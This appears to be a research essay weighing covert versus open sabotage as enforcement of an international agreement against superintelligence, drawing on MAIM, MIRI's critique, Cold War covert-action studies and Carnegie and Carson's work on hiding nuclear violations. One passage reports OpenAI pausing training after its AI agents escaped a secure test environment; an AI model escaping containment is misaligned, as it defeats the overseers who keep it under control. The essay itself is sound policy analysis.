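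This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that, if all other communication fails, early escalations on the ladder "themselves act as a message". Attacks that the target recognises do send a message, but the first two steps are espionage and covert sabotage, which the target won't notice if they go to plan. The target gets its first warning only when a secret operation goes wrong or the attacks become open. By then it has missed the chances to back down that the lower steps were supposed to give it. The attacker could explain itself to the target privately afterwards, but it would give up some of its secrecy.

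MIRI doubts that interference would stay hidden for long, because developers closely track a model's performance during training. They would lose time to the sabotage, but they could deal with a fault without knowing its cause by going back to the last good version of the model and continuing from there.

MIRI's critique gives some evidence of this from two tabletop exercises about AI rivalry, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The critique reports no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development, though it notes that the sample is limited. Players also risk nothing real. Still, the secret attacks don't seem to have frightened any of them into giving up.

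### What would set off an attack

Some of the published criticism of MAIM is weaker when applied to an agreement with written rules, because the critics have in mind a race between two superpowers with no agreement.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD stable. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line that triggers a response, a clear view of the threat, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of how the system works. It may also lack the other three: an ability to retaliate that survives a first strike, retaliation that would succeed, and weapons that stay under control. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI projects advance a little at a time, and no single step obviously justifies an attack.

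Hendrycks's preferred red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this line falls at about the last moment when anyone could react, and that developers will approach it gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that lines can be imprecise, just as courts manage with words such as "reasonable".

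An agreement could settle much of this dispute by setting earlier limits that outsiders can monitor. MIRI's critique recommends such limits, for example on chip production or on computing power in one place, and MIRI's later draft agreement sets a numerical ceiling on training. A state that exceeds such a ceiling has broken the rule even if its model is harmless.

Somebody still has to notice. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons why a rival might not:

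- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can make up for them. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason.
- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working at once.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival, since an agency that monitors a project can also steal from it.

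Arnold worries that a state will miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose there are 200 large computing projects and 10 of them are forbidden. Intelligence agencies correctly identify 95 per cent of the forbidden ones and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the others. On average they will pick out 9.5 forbidden projects and 9.5 lawful ones. Complying would still be much safer for a government, because each of its projects would face a 5 per cent risk of sabotage rather than 95 per cent. But half of the sabotage would hit states that had done nothing wrong, and if it was secret, nobody outside the enforcer's government could point out the mistakes.

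Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they think a race to superintelligence would have this problem with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can threaten to punish it, and under MAIM it can see inside its rival's projects only by making threats. An agreement avoids this problem for its members, who consent to inspections when they join, but not for states that stay outside.

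### Whether a state would dare, and whether the target would care

A state that is sure of a violation may still be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM attacks could themselves be deterred. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by crippling an American AI project. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

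*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) points out that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment, since a victim cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. A state enforcing MAIM therefore has less to fear from sabotaging a rival if it can hide, so other governments should find its threat to do so more believable. But secrecy also makes it harder for them to judge its ability to carry out the threat.

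Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This is a good answer to Wildeford and Delaney, and Libicki suggested much the same about anonymous retaliation. But the argument does not cover cases where the sabotage itself is hidden.

In an agreement led by the United States and China, the fear of retaliation would also be smaller if the violator were a third country with a modest army, but not if it were one of those two.

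Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that even a believable threat might fail. A state loses its programme whether it halts or suffers a MAIM attack, so it may as well try to continue. The dissenting government's calculation gave the same result when a ruined project brought it no extra loss. MIRI thinks that a delay would be a small loss next to the prospect of dominating the world, and that MAIM would therefore have to threaten harm beyond the project, which makes war more likely.

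Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat puts even a government determined to race at a disadvantage. It has to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research. It may also choose less risky methods if it knows that a recursion is especially likely to bring an attack. And if it continues after warnings and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will know how determined it is. The first two effects require only that the government believes the threat, but the third also requires that it noticed the warnings.

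The exchange continued in 2026, mostly among people who would rather not rely on the threat. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both make their societies and AI industries better able to absorb shocks. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment that would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first and does not try to limit the pace of AI progress.

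Neither plan would enforce an agreement that forbids superintelligence, but Mazarr's promise would be of some use to such an agreement. A threat against violators deters best if those who comply can be confident that nobody will attack them. An enforcer could promise to leave lawful projects alone while threatening the rest. But if it always acts in secret, a government that loses a lawful project to an ordinary fault may wonder whether the enforcer broke its promise.

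### Stopping every project instead

An enforcer might decide that deterrence does not matter if it can ruin every forbidden project, whatever the builders expected. Its sabotage would then have to succeed almost every time.

Suppose the enforcer stops each attempt independently with probability *s*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is then 1 − *s*ⁿ.

| Number of attempts | Enforcer stops 70% | Enforcer stops 90% | Enforcer stops 99% |
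|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 10% |

An enforcer that stops 90 per cent of attempts to break the agreement will probably have let at least one through after ten attempts. Even that rate is hard to achieve, because the enforcer has to find a project before it can ruin it. If it finds 95 per cent of projects and ruins 95 per cent of those it finds, it stops about 90 per cent.

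One country could make all ten attempts. If sabotage mostly delays projects, as MIRI argues, a stubborn government that starts again every year will make ten attempts in a decade, and MIRI expects that its agreement might have to last for decades.

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. If fear of sabotage prevented eight of the ten, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. To get the same result without deterrence, the enforcer would have to stop about 98 per cent of attempts instead of 90.

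Real attempts would not be independent. An enforcer that relied on one method might stop everyone or no one. In the extreme case, there would be only a 10 per cent chance that any project got through, but if one did, all ten would. Builders also learn from each attack. If the enforcer's chance of stopping an attempt fell from 90 per cent on the first to 80 on the second, and so on down to 50 on the fifth, the chance that at least one of the five got through would be 85 per cent, compared with 41 per cent at a steady 90. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect such a decline. Well-funded projects may use AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses, until an enforcer can threaten them only with missiles. The enforcer might improve as well, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

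The figures are also too harsh because they are based on counting every successful violation as equally bad. A model slightly over a treaty limit is not a catastrophe, and an enforcer that failed to stop it could still try to stop the next one.

The full ladder stops many more projects than secret sabotage alone. Suppose covert sabotage stops 70 per cent of projects, open cyberattacks stop half of those that remain, and strikes stop 80 per cent of the rest. Together they stop 97 per cent of projects, and the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 26 per cent, compared with 97 per cent under covert sabotage alone. But an enforcer that used the whole ladder against ten projects would attack about three of them openly, and other governments would hear about those attacks.

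The number of attempts to break an agreement depends partly on what each one costs. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that denial deters only if trying is expensive, since a state has little reason not to make a cheap attempt even when it will almost certainly fail. He is writing about attacks on AI projects, but the same applies to the projects themselves. If an enforcer stops nine attempts in ten, an attempt is still worth making when success is worth more than ten times the cost of trying. As the computation needed for a given level of capability falls, more governments will be able to afford an attempt at those odds.

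## The view that the governments that matter find out anyway

On this view, an enforcer can hide its sabotage from the public and still deter the few governments able to break the agreement, because those governments have large spy agencies that will find out about it. The two earlier views, by contrast, assume that a secret attack stays secret from everyone except, perhaps, its target.

Few governments could train a model near the frontier today, and the two leaders, the United States and China, have some of the most capable intelligence services in the world. Secret operations also tend to leak. If the governments an enforcer wants to deter are likely to learn of its sabotage anyway, it loses little deterrence by not acknowledging the sabotage publicly. The evidence for this view comes mostly from the Cold War, and none of it concerns AI.

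### What rivals knew about each other's secrets

Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for two years during the Korean War. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes American intelligence memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that describe a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union, involving as many as 30,000 Russians. The public learned of it in the early 1990s, from former pilots and Soviet archives. Arbitter (2020), in a *Book Review* of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, finds it arguably more surprising that American officials had known all along and had worked to keep the Soviet secret. But the United States was the target of the operation, not an onlooker, since its own pilots were fighting the Soviet aircraft.

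Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that governments sometimes use covert action to send messages. They used declassified files on Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan to compare what each side intended with what others inferred. Rivals and local allies both noticed the secret military aid and took it as a sign of determination. They found it convincing because the sponsor had spent money it could not recover and had risked both escalation by the other side and political trouble at home.

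These audiences already had a stake in the wars. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, Carson compares a covert threat to a dog whistle, which the target hears but the public and "third-party leaders" do not. The onlookers in an AI agreement would often be third-party leaders, so they would not notice such a threat. Sometimes even the target doesn't understand it. President Nixon simulated a nuclear alert during the Vietnam War to press Moscow towards a peace deal, but historians have found little evidence that the Soviet leaders believed the threat or even understood it.

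The research therefore applies best when the onlooker is a great power and a rival of the enforcer. If the United States sabotaged a banned project in a third country, Chinese intelligence would probably be watching American operations closely enough to suspect it. A government with no particular interest in either country would be less likely to notice.

Some secret killings were meant to influence people other than the victim. Hänni writes in *Intelligence and strategic communication* that the KGB, the Soviet security service, murdered defectors mainly to frighten other officers who might defect. Israel's Mossad poisoned the Palestinian militant Wadi Haddad in 1978, and its counterterrorism chief said that stories of such suffering reached other militants and changed their behaviour, though he had an interest in believing that the method worked. The KGB's audience also had an advantage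 that other governments would lack, because every Soviet officer knew what counted as treason and who punished it.

### Denials that fool nobody

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that the usual idea of plausible deniability confuses whether others can see who is behind an operation with whether the sponsor admits it. Many famous covert actions were visible even though the governments behind them did not acknowledge them. American newspapers discussed the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. When Britain ran a secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent the people in charge of it a Christmas card. Files from the former Soviet bloc show that Soviet intelligence knew about many supposedly secret Western operations.

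In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. After an untraceable operation, others would at best not suspect Britain and at worst be unable to prove its involvement. After a deniable one, there might be respectable evidence against Britain, but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. An enforcer that wanted other governments to learn of its sabotage would need the deniable kind, since an untraceable attack that goes to plan leaves their spies very little to find.

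Denials can be useful even when they are implausible. *Denying the Obvious* describes three survey experiments in which a denial that contradicted the public evidence still reduced demand for escalation among people in the target state. Governments can also hint. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have removed a reason for the Soviet Union to seek a settlement. Britain ended up hinting at more than it was doing. American officials went further and told the press about cyber operations against Iran and Russia. Such publicity makes it hard for a government to back down, according to Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020), but it also gives up much of the secrecy.

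Cormac and Aldrich's argument rests on historical cases, and historians can study only the operations that came to light. They accept that others must have stayed hidden, so their cases cannot show what share of covert operations leaks. They also say paramilitary operations were the hardest to deny, and some of these involved "secret armies" of up to 40,000 people. A small team that corrupted a training run would be much easier to hide. Rovner and colleagues argued that such small operations may achieve little, but an enforcer might still prefer them.

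### Guessing without proof

Other governments may work out who was responsible without a leak. The political scientist Michael Poznansky names three threats to plausible deniability in a review of research on the subject: leaks, rival intelligence services, and information and communication technology. Joseph and Malis (2026) point out in *Cover Stories* that all of these supply direct evidence, and that people also reason from circumstances. People know what a government wants and what its agencies can do, so they suspect that government when something happens that suits it and has no other obvious cause. In the paper's mathematical model, this suspicion is strongest where covert action is hard to detect, because an absence of evidence then proves little.

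A government can reduce the suspicion with a cover story, a public action that could also explain the result. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the enforcer is sabotaging a project. The project would fail 90 per cent of the time with sabotage and 20 per cent of the time without it. If the onlooker hears that the project has failed, it raises its estimate to 66 per cent. If the enforcer has also imposed a chip embargo, under which such projects fail 96 per cent of the time with sabotage and 60 per cent without it, the same news raises the estimate only to 41 per cent.

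This is a problem for an AI agreement, because sanctions are one of its ordinary penalties. If an enforcer used both sanctions and sabotage, other governments would credit the sanctions with some of the sabotage's results. They might fear sanctions more, but they would learn less about sabotage. Joseph and Malis support the model with a detailed study of the CIA operation that removed Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, in 1954. Observers at the time found the American cover story convincing, so onlookers do not always see through cover stories.

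When an event is clearly an attack, there can be few suspects. In *The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare*, Libicki (2012) imagines a nuclear bomb exploding in a suitcase in the United States in 1962. The explosion would destroy most of the forensic evidence, but only three other states had such weapons and only the Soviet Union had a motive. He adds that some special operations take so much skill that a flawless one points to the few countries capable of it. Sabotage of a well-defended AI project would probably narrow the suspects in the same way.

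### Why one government's private belief can be enough

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to be common knowledge, but deterring a single government requires much less. *The Cyber Deterrence Dilemma* (Kravetz, 2025) describes Henry Kissinger's view that deterrence is the product of three factors: the power to retaliate, the will to do so, and the potential aggressor's belief that retaliation would happen. On this view, deterrence fails if any factor is zero, but it doesn't depend on what anyone else believes.

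The dissenting government from earlier values racing alone at 12, holding back at 10 and having its project ruined at 7. Suppose its spies have convinced it that the enforcer would ruin each forbidden project with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. It does not know whether its rival knows this.

- If the rival holds back, racing is worth 9.5 and holding back is worth 10.
- If the rival races, holding back is worth 5 on average, because the government keeps its 10 if the rival's project is ruined and gets 0 if it succeeds. Racing as well gives it 7 if both projects are ruined, 12 if only the rival's is, −3 if only its own is, and 1 if both succeed. The average is 4.25.

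The government is better off holding back in both cases, so it doesn't need to know what its rival knows. Common knowledge matters when fear of sabotage alone wouldn't restrain a government, and it would race mainly because it expected others to.

This is an advantage of the view, because an enforcer can deter governments one at a time without any public statement. But a government's private belief in the sabotage does not reassure it that its rival will be deterred too. If the rival has heard nothing and starts a project, the first government's prospects fall from 10 to 5, and the enforcer has another project to stop. The first government is also unlikely to warn its rival, because that might reveal how it found out, so each government has to discover the sabotage for itself.

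### What a spy may fail to learn

Intelligence services may find out some of the four things listed earlier that an onlooker must learn, and miss others.

Of the things an intelligence agency might fail to learn, the attacker's identity matters least because, as Libicki suggested, an anonymous enforcer can still deter. Failing to learn the cause is more serious, because an agency that knows only that a project failed may blame bad engineering.

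The reason for an attack is probably the hardest thing to discover. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, a largely favourable review of Carson and Yarhi-Milo, asks how observers would know that a covert action was meant as a signal. Governments have many other reasons for secrecy, such as surprise, lower costs and the wish to hide hypocrisy. She writes that in some of their case studies the main message seems to be only that the state was willing to intervene covertly in that dispute. A government that learned of AI sabotage could likewise conclude only that the enforcer objected to that particular project and government.

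O'Rourke also asks why covert action would not look weak, since it costs less than open force and lets leaders avoid responsibility. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones, and in most of the covert cases the stakes were too low to justify an invasion. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when observers know a leader cannot use open force, they compare covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing instead. That answer works when the violator has nuclear weapons, because few governments would expect open strikes against it. If the violator is weak, observers might well conclude that the enforcer did not care enough to act openly.

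Cormac and Aldrich report that British raids in Indonesia in the 1960s did not have the deterrent effect Britain intended, because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor. If the message could get lost within the target's own army, a third government would have been even less likely to get it.

### One rumour with three explanations

Suppose an AI agreement is in force and an intelligence agency hears that a large training run in another country stopped suddenly in its third month. The managers have told the engineers to say nothing, and the project is replacing much of its hardware. The agency could explain these events in at least three ways.

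The developer may have chosen to stop the run. OpenAI paused some training runs in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns (Deutscher 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it paused training again in September after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment. The reasons for these pauses became public, but a foreign agency that knew only that a secret project's machines had gone idle would have to guess why.

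A competitor may also have sabotaged the run to get ahead, in which case it would have attacked whether or not the run was legal. The remaining possibility is that an enforcer sabotaged the run because it exceeded the limit. The managers' silence doesn't show which explanation is right, since they could be hiding an embarrassing fault, a security failure or a violation.

The choice matters a great deal to the onlooker. Suppose the onlooker is again the dissenting government, and any saboteur would have an even chance of ruining its project too. Suppose also that losing a lawful project would be a loss of 3 for it, the same as losing a forbidden one.

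| How the onlooker explains the rumour | Risk to a forbidden project | Risk to a lawful project | Value of breaking the agreement | Value of complying | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stopped the run | 0% | 0% | 12 | 10 | Breaks it |
| A competitor sabotaged it | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 8.5 | Breaks it |
| An enforcer sabotaged it | 50% | 0% | 9.5 | 10 | Complies |

The onlooker fears sabotage equally in the last two rows, but complying protects it only in the last. If it is unsure what stopped the run, it needs to be quite confident that it was enforcement before it complies. It has to put the chance of enforcement above 80 per cent if the only other possibility is that the developer stopped the run, and above two thirds if the only other possibility is that a competitor did.

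Means and motive do not help here, because the same states would be suspects under both explanations. The coalition in MIRI's draft would be led by the United States and China, which are also the two main competitors in AI. An observer could look for a pattern, such as several forbidden projects failing while similar lawful ones continued, but a few cases would not establish one. A confidential report from the enforcer to the other members would settle the matter more quickly, but would make the sabotage somewhat less secret.

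### Onlookers without spies

The view is also weaker for governments with small intelligence services. Suppose ten governments could break the agreement. Five have good services and an 80 per cent chance of learning of any act of sabotage, and the other five have a 20 per cent chance. On average, five of the ten will not learn of it. As open-weight models and cheaper training bring more governments within reach of the draft's limits, most of these governments are likely to be in the second group.

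Companies have the same problem. They train most of the leading models, but they have no foreign intelligence service, and their own government may not tell them what it knows. A board deciding whether to approve a forbidden training run could therefore be less afraid of sabotage than its government is. This matters most in countries where the government does not supervise its developers closely.

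Governments and companies without good information may also believe in sabotage that never happened. According to a memoir that Cormac and Aldrich cite, people widely believed during the insurgency in Iraq that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment for shipment to Israel. Libicki warns that once states disguise attacks as accidents, many accidents will begin to look like attacks, and attackers may get credit for far more than they did. A small state that believed the great powers routinely wrecked other countries' projects would have little reason to keep to the agreement's limits.

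## The view that secrecy protects the agreement

The three views so far disagree about how much deterrence an enforcer loses by acting in secret, but all assume, as Bentham did, that it would want other governments to know about its punishments if telling them had no drawbacks. But Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that news of one violation can lead other states to break the same rule, so an enforcer that cares about the rule will sometimes hide a violation it has discovered. They call this *obfuscation*, and their evidence comes from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not discuss sabotage, but their argument is relevant to it because an enforcer can hardly explain a punishment without revealing the violation.

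### How news of a violation can spread it

Most scholars of international agreements think openness helps. A state that expects to hear about cheating is less afraid of being the only one to comply, and governments that know who cheated can act together against the culprit. Carnegie and Carson agree that openness often helps, but they describe two ways publicity does harm.

One effect of exposing violations has been called pessimism. People obey many rules partly because they believe nearly everybody else does, and sociologists noticed decades ago that hidden rule-breaking helps preserve this belief. More recent studies, on subjects from drinking to tax reporting, found that people become more willing to break a rule when they learn how many others break it. Similarly, a government that learned of several secret nuclear programmes might conclude that other states cared less about the rule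 against them than it had thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to its own reputation. The effect is probably strongest when a rule is new, and it disappears if governments already assume that cheating is common.

The other way violations spread is through threat, and a single violation is enough if it endangers somebody. A state that learns its neighbour is building a bomb may want one for protection, whatever it thinks of the rule. Tax evasion does not spread this way, because one person's evasion does not endanger the neighbours.

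An AI agreement would be exposed to both mechanisms because it would be new and few states would be able to break it, so a single violation would be a large share of all possible violations. The threat mechanism also appears in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where a state that is sure its rival is racing does better to race too.

### When an enforcer should hide a violation

Carnegie and Carson turn the argument into a game between an enforcer, E, a possible violator, A, and an onlooker, B.

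1. Chance determines whether A would gain a lot or a little from breaking the rule. A knows which, and decides whether to break it.
2. E sees what A did, but B does not. Chance also determines whether E can punish A severely or only mildly.
3. If A has broken the rule, E either publicises the violation or hides it. E can withhold evidence but cannot invent it.
4. If E publicises the violation, A can stop, in which case E forgives it, or carry on and take the punishment.
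5. B decides whether to break the rule too.

E wants as many states as possible to comply, and hiding a violation has a small downside for it. E therefore has reason to hide a violation only from an onlooker that would copy A, since hiding it wouldn't change what an onlooker does if it would break the rule anyway or would never break it.

Suppose that B values each complying state at 5, itself included, and values having a forbidden weapon at 3, plus a further 4 if the weapon matches one that A has. When A complies, B gets 10 by complying and 8 by violating. When A violates, B gets 5 by complying and 7 by violating. B therefore wants to do whatever A does. If B doesn't know what A is doing, it complies as long as it thinks A is more likely than not to be complying. If B puts the chance at 60 per cent and E stays silent, B complies. If E reveals that A has broken the rule and A refuses to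 stop, B breaks it as well, which leaves E with two violators instead of one.

If A would stop once exposed, E does better to publicise the violation, because B then sees that A is complying again and has no reason to arm. The table shows the result for each combination and the nuclear programmes that Carnegie and Carson assign to it.

| | A would stop if exposed | A would not stop |
|---|---|---|
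| **Low risk that B would follow** | Publicise (Algeria, Libya) | Publicise (Brazil, Argentina) |
| **High risk that B would follow** | Publicise (North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990) | Hide (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990) |

Hiding also works only if B is uncertain. In the online appendix to Carnegie and Carson's article, E never hides a violation when everybody's interests are known, because B can work out what A did. When B is uncertain, a strong enforcer's silence is more reassuring than a weak one's. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is the sort of state that complies, and knows that E could force half of the other sort to stop and would announce it. If B hears no announcement, it raises its estimate to 57 per cent and complies.

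The algebra supports only the threat mechanism. The proofs assume that a state's gain from complying does not depend on how many others comply, which rules out the pessimism mechanism. The case for that mechanism therefore depends on the historical documents.

### Thirteen secret nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the United States, the nuclear treaty's strongest supporter and usually the best-informed government. They looked for states that pursued nuclear weapons in secret after the rule against doing so took shape in the late 1960s, and that had not yet openly shown a weapon. This gave 13 cases, counting Iraq twice. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American files remain classified, and Syria because Washington knew no more than other governments.

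They used declassified American records, and secondary sources where necessary, to work out whether officials at the time expected the violator to give in, and how many other states officials expected to respond with weapons programmes of their own. They rated the regional danger as high if officials expected more than one state to do so. They also judged how strong the rule was in each period, and found it most fragile from 1968 to 1978 and strongest after 1990.

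The American response matched the theory in all 13 cases. South Korea is typical of the cases in which the United States chose publicity. In 1975 American officials concluded that South Korea was working towards a bomb, and they worried about the effect on Japan and North Korea. But South Korea depended on the United States for trade, loans and protection, so the officials expected it to give in. They threatened to cut its military aid, consulted possible nuclear suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

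Officials expected pressure on Brazil to fail but saw little danger that other states would follow it, so they did not hide its programme. The pressure made Brazil and Argentina angry enough to put aside their own quarrel and cooperate on nuclear technology. In the 1980s, American intelligence noticed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and policymakers ignored it. But after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Washington exposed the programme and supported inspections.

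Officials also gave written reasons similar to the theory's. A CIA analysis from 1975 argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, others would react to a suspicion rather than a certainty. An intelligence assessment from the mid-1980s argued that the rule might become "psychologically harder to breach" the longer nobody broke it openly.

A perfect score on 13 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carnegie and Carson rated both the causes and the outcomes themselves, using many of the same files, and some of the cases don't fit neatly. India tested a nuclear device openly in 1974, so Washington could hide only its belief that the test had a military purpose. In 1977 the United States publicly took credit for stopping a South African test, and only later turned to secrecy. Publicising Pakistan's programme would have obliged Congress to cut off aid to an ally, and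 Carnegie and Carson admit that this was reason enough to hide it.

They also answer some rival explanations. The United States was not simply protecting its friends, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally. It was also not hiding its failures to avoid looking weak, since it publicised the Brazilian and Argentine programmes even though it did not expect to stop them.

The records show what American officials feared, but they are much weaker evidence of what other governments would have done. The best evidence on that point is Pakistan's decision to build a bomb, which Carnegie and Carson attribute mainly to domestic and security concerns that grew after India's test. Pakistan was responding to a rival's visible violation, as the threat mechanism predicts.

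### Israel's undeclared bomb

Carnegie and Carson discuss Israel at greater length than any other case. In November 1968 Israel agreed to buy Phantom fighter jets from the United States and promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The two governments never settled what "introduce" meant. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969...*, a collection of declassified files, report that the American negotiator, Paul Warnke, took it to mean having the parts of a weapon. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that in his personal view it meant testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging it. On Rabin's reading, Israel could own a bomb without breaking its promise.

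By early 1969 Warnke was convinced that Israel was, for practical purposes, a nuclear power, and he urged the new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, to press Israel to stop. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret review in April. The State Department wanted to try persuasion first, while the Pentagon wanted to make tough demands from the start. Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that without pressure the United States would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel".

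Kissinger took a different position in his July draft memo to Nixon. He doubted that Washington could make Israel give up weapons it might already have, but he thought it could persuade Israel to keep them secret. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". According to Carnegie and Carson, officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and later seek their own bombs. A State Department paper warned that states elsewhere would also be less likely to sign the treaty. The first fear is an example of the threat mechanism, and the second is close to pessimism.

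The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) describes what followed. On 29 July, Packard and a State Department colleague asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the treaty and what its promise meant. Nixon had ruled out threatening to withhold the jets, and Rabin gave no answers. On 26 September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. No written record of the conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test, declare or display a weapon, and the White House then stopped pressing. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign. Washington ended its yearly visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona without telling lower-level officials, some of whom were still trying to arrange another in June.

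Carnegie and Carson treat Israel as a state that would not have given in, and the files show that Kissinger thought so too. But they also show that the Pentagon's leaders wanted to find out whether Israel would give in, and that the president refused to use the strongest form of pressure available. An enforcer that prefers not to confront a violator has a motive to decide that confrontation would be useless. In an AI agreement, the same bias could make a government too quick to hide a friendly state's violation.

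The secret did not last. The New York Times reported in July 1970, ten months after the meeting, that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. In 1975 the State Department still declined to tell Congress that it was certain. Officials had expected leaks but hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' programmes by five to ten years. Egypt never built a bomb, but nobody can say how much American silence contributed. Much of the world already suspected that Israel's weapons existed, so if the policy worked at all, it worked mostly because neither government acknowledged them.

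### What habitual hiding costs

An enforcer that sometimes hides violations cannot convince anyone that no violations have occurred. Carnegie and Carson point out that even if it promises to report everything, other states know it will be tempted to break that promise when it finds a violation that it cannot stop and that others would copy. A state that hears of no violations may therefore suspect a hidden one and arm itself against a neighbour that has done nothing wrong.

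The onlooker in the earlier example complied because it put the chance that A was complying at 60 per cent. If it then hears a rumour that is twice as likely to arise when A is cheating as when A is complying, its estimate falls to 43 per cent and it breaks the rule. If it knew that the enforcer announced every violation, it could ignore the rumour, because there had been no announcement.

In the appendix to their article, Carnegie and Carson sketch what happens when the game repeats. If A keeps violating and E keeps hiding it, B gradually learns the truth from other sources. Eventually B breaks the rule whenever it hears nothing, and hiding no longer works. E then has to report what it finds, but it is less credible and less able to deter A than it was at the start. A monitor that must report every violation avoids this decline, but its reports lead to some imitation that a secretive enforcer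 would have prevented. Carnegie and Carson conclude that hiding prevents more proliferation in the short term, but that the world is safer in the long term with monitors that cannot hide violations.

Carnegie and Carson suggest that governments may have strengthened the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, partly because American secrecy had damaged confidence in the rules. Before 1991 the agency had never carried out a special inspection of a suspect site. In 2019 they returned to the question of how an enforcer can pass secret evidence to such a body.

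The slow loss of confidence matters more for an AI agreement that may have to last for decades than it would in a brief crisis. An enforcer could probably hide one violation in the first years with little harm, but it could not keep doing so.

### Adding secret punishment to the model

In Carnegie and Carson's game, E can punish A only after publicising the violation. A saboteur can punish A without publicising the violation. The extension below adds this option to the game, and its conclusions are not Carnegie and Carson's.

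Suppose A would keep violating the agreement even if exposed, and B would copy A if it learned of the violation but comply otherwise. E gains 10 for each state that complies, loses 1 if it hides a violation, and loses 2 if it carries out sabotage. Without sabotage, E gets 9 by hiding the violation and 0 by publicising it. Sabotage changes these figures as follows.

| What E does | The sabotage ends the project | The sabotage only delays it |
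|---|---|---|
| Sabotages and publicises | 18 | −2 |
| Sabotages and stays silent | 17 | 7 |

If the sabotage ends the project, E does slightly better to reveal both the violation and its own response. B learns that A broke the rule, but also that A has no forbidden system, so B has nothing to match. The figures don't include the further benefit of B learning what happens to violators. If the sabotage only delays the project, E does much better to stay silent, because B would learn from the publicity that A is still trying and would start a project of its own. A silent delay gives E only 7, compared with 9 for hiding the violation and doing nothing, so the operation is justified only if the delay itself is worth more than 2.

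E often won't know which column it is in. On these numbers, it should go public only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the project is over. If E also valued deterring other governments at 4, the threshold would drop to 50 per cent. An enforcer that cares about general deterrence should therefore disclose more of its sabotage than one that considers only A and B.

Rovner and colleagues found that sabotage is better at delaying a committed programme than at ending it. If that holds for AI, most sabotage belongs in the right-hand column, where the enforcer should keep quiet. Silence protects the agreement from imitation but does not frighten onlookers, so defending secrecy this way means giving up general deterrence. Other governments must then have another reason to comply, such as believing that everybody else does.

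Three conditions limit the argument further.

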